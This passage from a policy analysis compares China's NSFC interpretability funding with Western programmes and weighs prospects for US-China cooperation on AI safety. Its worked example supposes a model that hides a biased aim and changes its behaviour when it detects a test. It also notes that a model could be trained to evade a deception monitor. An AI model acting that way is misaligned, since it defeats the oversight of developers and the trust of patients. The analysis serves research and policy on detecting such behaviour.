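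The methods also miss a lot. Anthropic's researchers wrote that their technique for tracing a model's computation gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt took hours to analyse. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in early 2025 that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a simple method that fits a weighted sum of a layer's activity to labelled examples. In December 2025 the team argued that researchers should start from a specific safety problem rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks, measure progress on a task they can check, and try the simplest method first.

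Some researchers still aim for stricter guarantees. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), funded by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, uses knowledge of a model's internal workings to prove how well it performs. This is close to the kind of theory the NSFC wants, but the proof applies to one trained model.

Chinese researchers do such work too. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, studied how a network combines its inputs. For two words, the interaction is

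I = v(both) − v(first alone) − v(second alone) + v(neither)

where v is the network's output when it can see only those words. "Hot" and "dog" have a strong interaction if the network recognises food only when it sees both. Ren and colleagues, who work at two Chinese universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proved that networks learn interactions in two phases. They first discard the complicated ones and keep the simple ones, then gradually add more complicated ones, which is where overfitting begins.

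### What Western funders pay for

The US government pays for theory much like the NSFC's. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book on the mathematics of deep learning, draws on work by Yi Ma's team at Berkeley. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the private Simons Foundation and the Office of Naval Research supported that work. The same three funders supported *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which is much closer to mechanistic interpretability. Part of that support came through a programme on the theoretical foundations of deep learning, so a grant for "theory" can lead to work on controlling models. The label on the NSFC's grants is likewise a limited guide to the research they fund.

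DARPA moved on to other questions. In the same 2021 slides, Turek proposed judging an AI's decisions when there is no right answer by comparing them with those of human decision-makers. He called the degree of similarity "alignment", a narrower meaning than the word has in AI safety. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan announced a new DARPA-led program with the NSF and the Commerce Department's AI centre on interpretability, control and robustness. The Action Plan gave no budget or start date for the program.

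Other funders start from alignment. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences compares the development of frontier AI to alchemy and sets three aims: to explain and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and interventions that still work in new conditions, and to oversee systems that outperform their human supervisors or interact with each other. Understanding a model's internals is a means to these ends. For instance, one open question for Schmidt Sciences is when changing features inside a model works better than ordinary training on its behaviour.

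The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, has a shorter statement of purpose. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) describes the field it supports as ensuring that advanced AI develops in line with human interests and values. Its 2025 call for proposals offered over 15 million pounds (about 20 million dollars), with grants of up to 1 million pounds each. This was more than twice the size of the NSFC plan's largest call. The project's backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's AI safety institute.

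The plan shares one scientific question with these programmes. Schmidt Sciences wants to know why training settles on one solution when many fit the data equally well, and how the model's design and the training process influence which one it settles on. The Shanghai experiment with the missing pair of symbols addresses the same question. But Schmidt Sciences wants the answer because the solution might be a harmful goal. The NSFC wants better AI methods and scientific applications, and says in its guides that the plan should support China's dominant position in international competition in science and technology.

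### A diagnosis that is right for the wrong reason

In 2025 the NSFC offered a key support grant for an explainable model that diagnoses rare diseases from genetic and clinical data. Suppose such a model correctly identifies a disease from a laboratory code, because most of the confirmed cases came from one specialist hospital and its code appears on their records. The model would score well on test data from the same hospitals but fail elsewhere.

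Developers could use the kind of theory the NSFC plan calls for to foresee this problem before they train anything. If the code and the disease nearly always occur together, training on the data will do little to make the model favor the gene over the code. Condensation might even make the problem worse, because the code is the simplest solution here, while in the Shanghai experiment the simplest solution was also the right one. The theory would not show which solution this particular model had learned. Developers could do more with a built-in rule, such as one that allows a diagnosis only when the patient has a variant known to cause the disease. But for many rare diseases nobody knows the variant, and doctors most need help with patients who have those diseases.

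A DARPA-style explanation might highlight the laboratory code, and an attentive doctor would see that something was wrong. But the diagnosis is correct, and a doctor who already agrees with it has little reason to study the explanation. DARPA's studies found that explanations helped most when the AI was mistaken.

A researcher using mechanistic methods could look for a feature that represents the code, change it, and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, and changing the feature for the gene has no effect, the model is basing its diagnosis on the code rather than the gene. It would be easier to change the code in the patient's record and run the model again, which requires no interpretability methods. Google DeepMind's team would try this sort of simple method first.

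A harder case is a model that hides its aims, such as one that has learned to favour one company's drug only when it detects that it is not being tested. A rule that ties diagnoses to genes would not restrict its advice on drugs. If the model writes its own explanations, it can give a plausible medical reason for each prescription. A heat map would probably highlight the same symptoms as for a model without this bias. Changing patients' records would not reveal the bias either if the model detected the test.

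Of the three approaches, only mechanistic interpretability has a real chance here. Researchers might find a feature that is active when the model detects a test, switch it off, and see whether the prescriptions change. If they found nothing, they could not conclude that the model was honest, because their methods explain only part of what it does. A hospital would also be at a disadvantage compared with Anthropic's teams, who knew there was a hidden objective to find.

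## What the plan means for international dialogue on AI safety

The United States and China now hold official talks on AI risks, but explainability has not visibly been part of them. The two governments agreed to the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). By late September they had held a first session during trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both.

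The two governments use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but Xinhua's list still has "AI".

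The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement, and neither account mentions whether the November exchange took place. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

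Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods of testing models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Interpretability could eventually help with the testing. China's foreign ministry welcomes the bilateral talks but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

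### The scientists' channel

Researchers have gone further than their governments in international dialogue on AI safety. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the AI safety institutes of countries such as the UK. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and much of its work is representing China in discussions abroad. Its member institutions conduct the research on interpretability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, employs some of the researchers who proved that networks learn simple interactions before complicated ones.

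The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, participants including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao signed a statement about keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control. They pointed to evidence that models can deceive their developers, and asked for red lines that countries can verify. They also called for research on detecting deception in the near term and on systems that are "safe by design" in the longer term. The statement does not single out interpretability. The plan's built-in rules, such as conservation of energy, make a network safe by design in a small way, but they do not prevent it from deceiving people.

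The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is a list of research priorities by scientists from China, the US and other countries. It covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them once they are in use. Interpretability is one of many topics it lists, as a way to examine models. The Singapore Consensus also argues that rivals have reason to share some safety research, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

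In both documents, "alignment" concerns what an AI system is trying to do, but in the plan's guides it refers only to matching different kinds of data. A Chinese scientist who signed both documents and also held a grant under the plan would therefore have to use the word in two senses.

### Opacity as common ground

The simplest case for bringing the plan into these discussions is this:

1. Both governments regard opaque models as a defect.
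2. Researchers in both countries publish their basic work on the problem.
3. So explainability is common ground, and a good place to start.

The first premise holds. The NSFC identifies poor explainability as a problem in all five guides, and the national standards committee TC260 lists it as a risk. In the US, the White House announced a DARPA-led interpretability program in its 2025 AI Action Plan. The second premise mostly holds too, at least for universities. The Shanghai experiment on how starting weights affect reasoning is public and in English, so anyone can check it.

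The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because people can agree on a problem without agreeing on how to solve it. For example, a mathematician funded by the plan might offer a convergence theorem, while an American official might want to know whether a model behaves deceptively.

A more serious objection is that the NSFC created the plan to help China compete, not for the common good. It writes in the guides that the plan should support China's 主导地位 (a "dominant" or, more mildly, "leading" position) in a new round of international competition in science and technology. Chinese funding documents often justify research by appealing to national strength, so the sentence is weak evidence of what individual researchers want. But it is the funder's stated purpose, and the NSFC names no international safety goal alongside it.

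The research also helps people build stronger models. The 2026 project on training dynamics has to produce an architecture that beats the standard Transformer, and good tuning rules would reduce the computing that any large training run needs. Suppose such a rule halved the computing needed to reach a given ability. If an American company had ten units of computing and a Chinese company had one, the ratio would stay at ten to one. But an ability that used to take 1.5 units would now take 0.75, so the Chinese company could reach it. An American official who wants to keep certain abilities out of China would care about this even if the paper were public and American companies gained as much from it.

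Bessent is one such official. He described the lead of US laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting.

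Defenders of the argument can reply that Western interpretability has the same double use. In 2022, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere designed an alternative to the Transformer partly by testing it on a pattern-copying task taken from interpretability research. Both countries also use competitive language. The US AI Action Plan, whose full title begins with "Winning the Race", announces the interpretability program and calls for American technological dominance.

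This argument rebuts the charge that the Chinese plan is unusually suspect. It also justifies talking about opacity and comparing published results, which commits neither side to helping the other. It does not make sharing safe, because when two countries fear each other's progress, both have reason to hold back.

### Does the plan count as investment in alignment?

A diplomat might also cite the plan as proof that China invests in alignment, reasoning that people cannot align systems they do not understand and that the plan funds research on understanding them.

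The first step is debatable, because developers already use training methods to change a model's behaviour without explaining it. The last step is a larger problem, because someone can understand why wide networks generalize without knowing what a particular model's goals are.

The guides don't support the claim either, since none of them mentions human values, deception or loss of control. The team on training dynamics could also meet all of its targets without checking whether a model deceives its users.

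A funder's intentions arguably matter less than the results. Theory grants in the US contributed to work on steering and monitoring models, and the plan's grants might do the same. With a good theory of grokking, for instance, evaluators might be able to predict when a model will suddenly gain an ability and retest the model then.

This would be a real contribution to safety, but as a by-product it is poor evidence of what the government has decided to fund. The NSFC would have no reason to consider the plan a failure if the theory turned out to be useless for alignment. The NSFC's two special calls from 2024 are better evidence of Chinese investment in safety, because they name safety alignment as a research topic. The calls are small, but their text supports a negotiator's claim that China funds this work.

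This plan's omission of alignment also does not mean that China neglects it, just as a US theory programme without alignment would not mean that the US neglects it.

### Is interpretability easier for rivals to share?

Even if the plan is not alignment research, rivals might be able to work together on its subject. The argument is that interpretability researchers examine existing models instead of building better ones, can work on small public models without revealing secrets, and produce results that others can check. If all three claims are true, interpretability research should be easier to share than most safety research.

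In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. This precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the most detailed study of the question. For each kind of research, they ask whether working on it together could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

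They apply these tests to four areas. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safe it is. The table summarizes their reasoning.

| Risk | Verification | Protocols | Infrastructure | Evaluations |
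|---|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI everywhere | Unlikely for most claims | Unlikely on established topics | Possible, as tools have many uses | Mostly indirect |
| Rival gains more | Avoidable if limited to known facts | Minimal | Fairly unlikely, as all parties have access | Real if partners share ways to draw out a model's full abilities |
| Sensitive information | Possible, for example about chips or data centres | Avoidable | Possible if it builds on national systems | Depends on the subject; high for cyberattacks |
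| Opening to do harm | Hidden flaws that let a country fake compliance | Little, though states may bend standards in their favour | Misuse and tampering | Low for shared benchmarks, higher for joint tests |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperating on verification and protocols is less risky for rivals than cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. They did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation, so they rank these areas only by risk.

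Interpretability is not one of the paper's four areas. The paper mentions a software package for studying the inside of models, but as an example of infrastructure, which is one of the harder areas. It therefore does not prove that interpretability is suitable for cooperation between rivals.

The four tests are still useful, and interpretability gets mixed results. It does well on sensitive information as long as the model is public. Bucknall and colleagues similarly think the theory of evaluation is unlikely to leak secrets because it is so basic. But researchers studying a company's best private model need its weights or its internal activity, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Unlike the nuclear lock, an interpretability tool is hard to demonstrate on such a model without that access.

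Sharing can also help someone do harm. If a developer relies on a certain internal signal to catch deception, a rival who knows the signal could train a model not to produce it. Sharing much of the plan's theory also carries a greater risk of making AI more powerful than sharing work in any of the four areas, because better models are one of the plan's aims.

Interpretability might itself become a means of verification. Two governments could agree not to deploy models with some dangerous property, and then use interpretability to check compliance. This would be very valuable, but it requires showing that a model lacks the property, which current methods cannot do reliably.

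So the argument holds for basic research on public models, but not for the private models that worry governments most. The incident channel that Xi and Trump agreed to is an easier place to begin. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, whom to notify and what to tell them. Neither task requires anyone to give others access to a model. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is in one of the harder areas for cooperation, though the difficulty depends largely on what the tests are for.

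### Who can take part

A foreign laboratory cannot join the plan directly. Applicants need a senior professional title and must apply through a host institution registered with the NSFC. The guides offer no matching money from foreign funders. Hong Kong universities apply through research institutes they have set up on the mainland. The NSFC's general rules do let scientists based abroad join a mainland team as individuals, and a joint university such as NYU Shanghai can be a host. These routes suit a professor who already has a Chinese partner but are little use to an AI safety organisation in London or Berkeley.

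The main government framework between the United States and China is the science and technology agreement they first signed in 1979 and renewed in December 2024 for five years. It now covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI. It also adds terms on transparency, equal access to data and the safety of researchers. Deep learning theory is basic research about an excluded technology, so the agreement is a poor basis for working with the plan, though it does not forbid professors from writing papers together.

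But other rules make them careful. American researchers with federal grants have to disclose support from abroad, which would include an NSFC grant. Since 2022, US law has also kept members of certain foreign talent programmes off federally funded projects. Bucknall and colleagues describe the usual checks on academics who work with partners in a rival country: whether the results could be misused, and whether the partner has military links or belongs to an institution on a sanctions list. A theorist at a Chinese university might pass these checks easily, but the same plan pays for work on aerospace engines, and a cautious university lawyer may not distinguish the theorist's work from the engine research.

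Even so, the two countries' scientists are used to working together. In 2017 China overtook the UK as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues report that it has kept that place since, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### What remains possible

Exchanges that need no joint grant or private model are the most realistic, and the plan's theory is well suited to some of them.

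Replication is the cheapest option. A run in the 2026 training-dynamics project might take five days on one data-centre chip, which costs a few hundred dollars to rent for that long. For less than a small research grant, an American group could repeat such a run dozens of times to test whether the project's tuning rules hold on other data. The Shanghai experiment with number sequences costs even less to repeat, and a safety researcher could adapt it by using training data that fits both a harmless goal and a harmful one.

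Open models help because neither side has to ask for access. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of strong models, so foreign researchers can study them in detail. Chinese researchers can also study open American models. In 2024, a group led by Fudan University in Shanghai trained 256 sparse autoencoders on one from Meta and released them publicly.

Shared benchmarks would take more organisation. For example, organisers could train small public models to have a hidden objective, as Anthropic did with its own model, and teams in both countries could try to find it. Theorists could predict from the training setup what the model had learned, and mechanistic researchers could examine its internals. Because the organisers would know the objective, they could check the answers, and no team would have to rely on a rival's claims. The benchmark would also test whether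 the plan's theory helps find hidden goals, with little risk to either side.

A shared computing cluster, which Bucknall and colleagues also discuss, is much less likely now that the US restricts even rented chips.

All of this depends on researchers releasing their code, data and trained models. The NSFC's data-sharing rules do not guarantee access for foreigners, but the NSFC already requires an open database from the fusion project, and it could likewise require the training-dynamics team to publish its code and saved models.
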